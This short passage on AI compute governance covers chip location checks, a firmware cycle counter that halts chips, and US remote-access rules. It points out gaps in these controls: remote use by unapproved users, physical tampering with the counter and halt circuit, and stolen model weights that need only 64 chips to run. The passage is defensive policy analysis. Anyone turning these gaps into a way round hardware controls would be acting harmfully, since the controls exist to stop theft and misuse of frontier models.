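A licensed chip in an approved place can still serve an unapproved user over the internet. Neither a location check nor Petrie's cycle count shows who is sending it work. US rules on remote access, which took effect in November 2026, address this through the companies that rent out the chips.

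Petrie's firmware design also has no special protection against someone who opens the hardware and tampers with the cycle counter or the circuit that halts the chip. It relies on such attacks being expensive and hard to repeat across thousands of chips. This is a reasonable defence against an unauthorised training run, since frontier developers typically use more than 100,000 accelerators. But a thief running one stolen copy of a model like K3 needs to modify only 64 chips, and a smaller model may need only one.
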